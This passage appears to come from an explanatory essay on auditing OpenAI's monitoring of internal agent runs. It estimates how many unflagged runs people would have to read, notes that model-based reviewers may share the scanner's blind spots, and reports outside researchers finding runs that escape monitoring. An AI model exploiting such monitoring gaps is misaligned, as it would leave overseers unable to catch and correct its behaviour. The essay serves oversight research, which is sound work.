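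Such an audit would take a very long time if people read runs at random. To be 95% confident that missed problems are rarer than one in 20,000, the rate at which people saw alerts in the earlier calculation, they would have to read about 60,000 unflagged runs and find no problems. At ten minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or more than five working years. A practical audit has to focus on the runs that seem riskiest or use language models for most of the reading. If those models resemble the ones in the scanner, they are likely to miss the same problems.

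OpenAI could compare its monitoring with methods that don't start from ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) also covers fixed tests and adversarial auditing, in which investigators try to bring out bad behaviour. If the investigators find a new kind of problem, staff can search saved transcripts for it and check whether the scanner ever flagged it. AISI's audit of its past evaluations works similarly.

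All of these checks cover only the runs that the monitoring system receives. A run that never reaches the scanner can't produce an alert, however good the scanner is and however carefully people read what it flags. OpenAI said in March that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside researchers have since found gaps in its monitoring.
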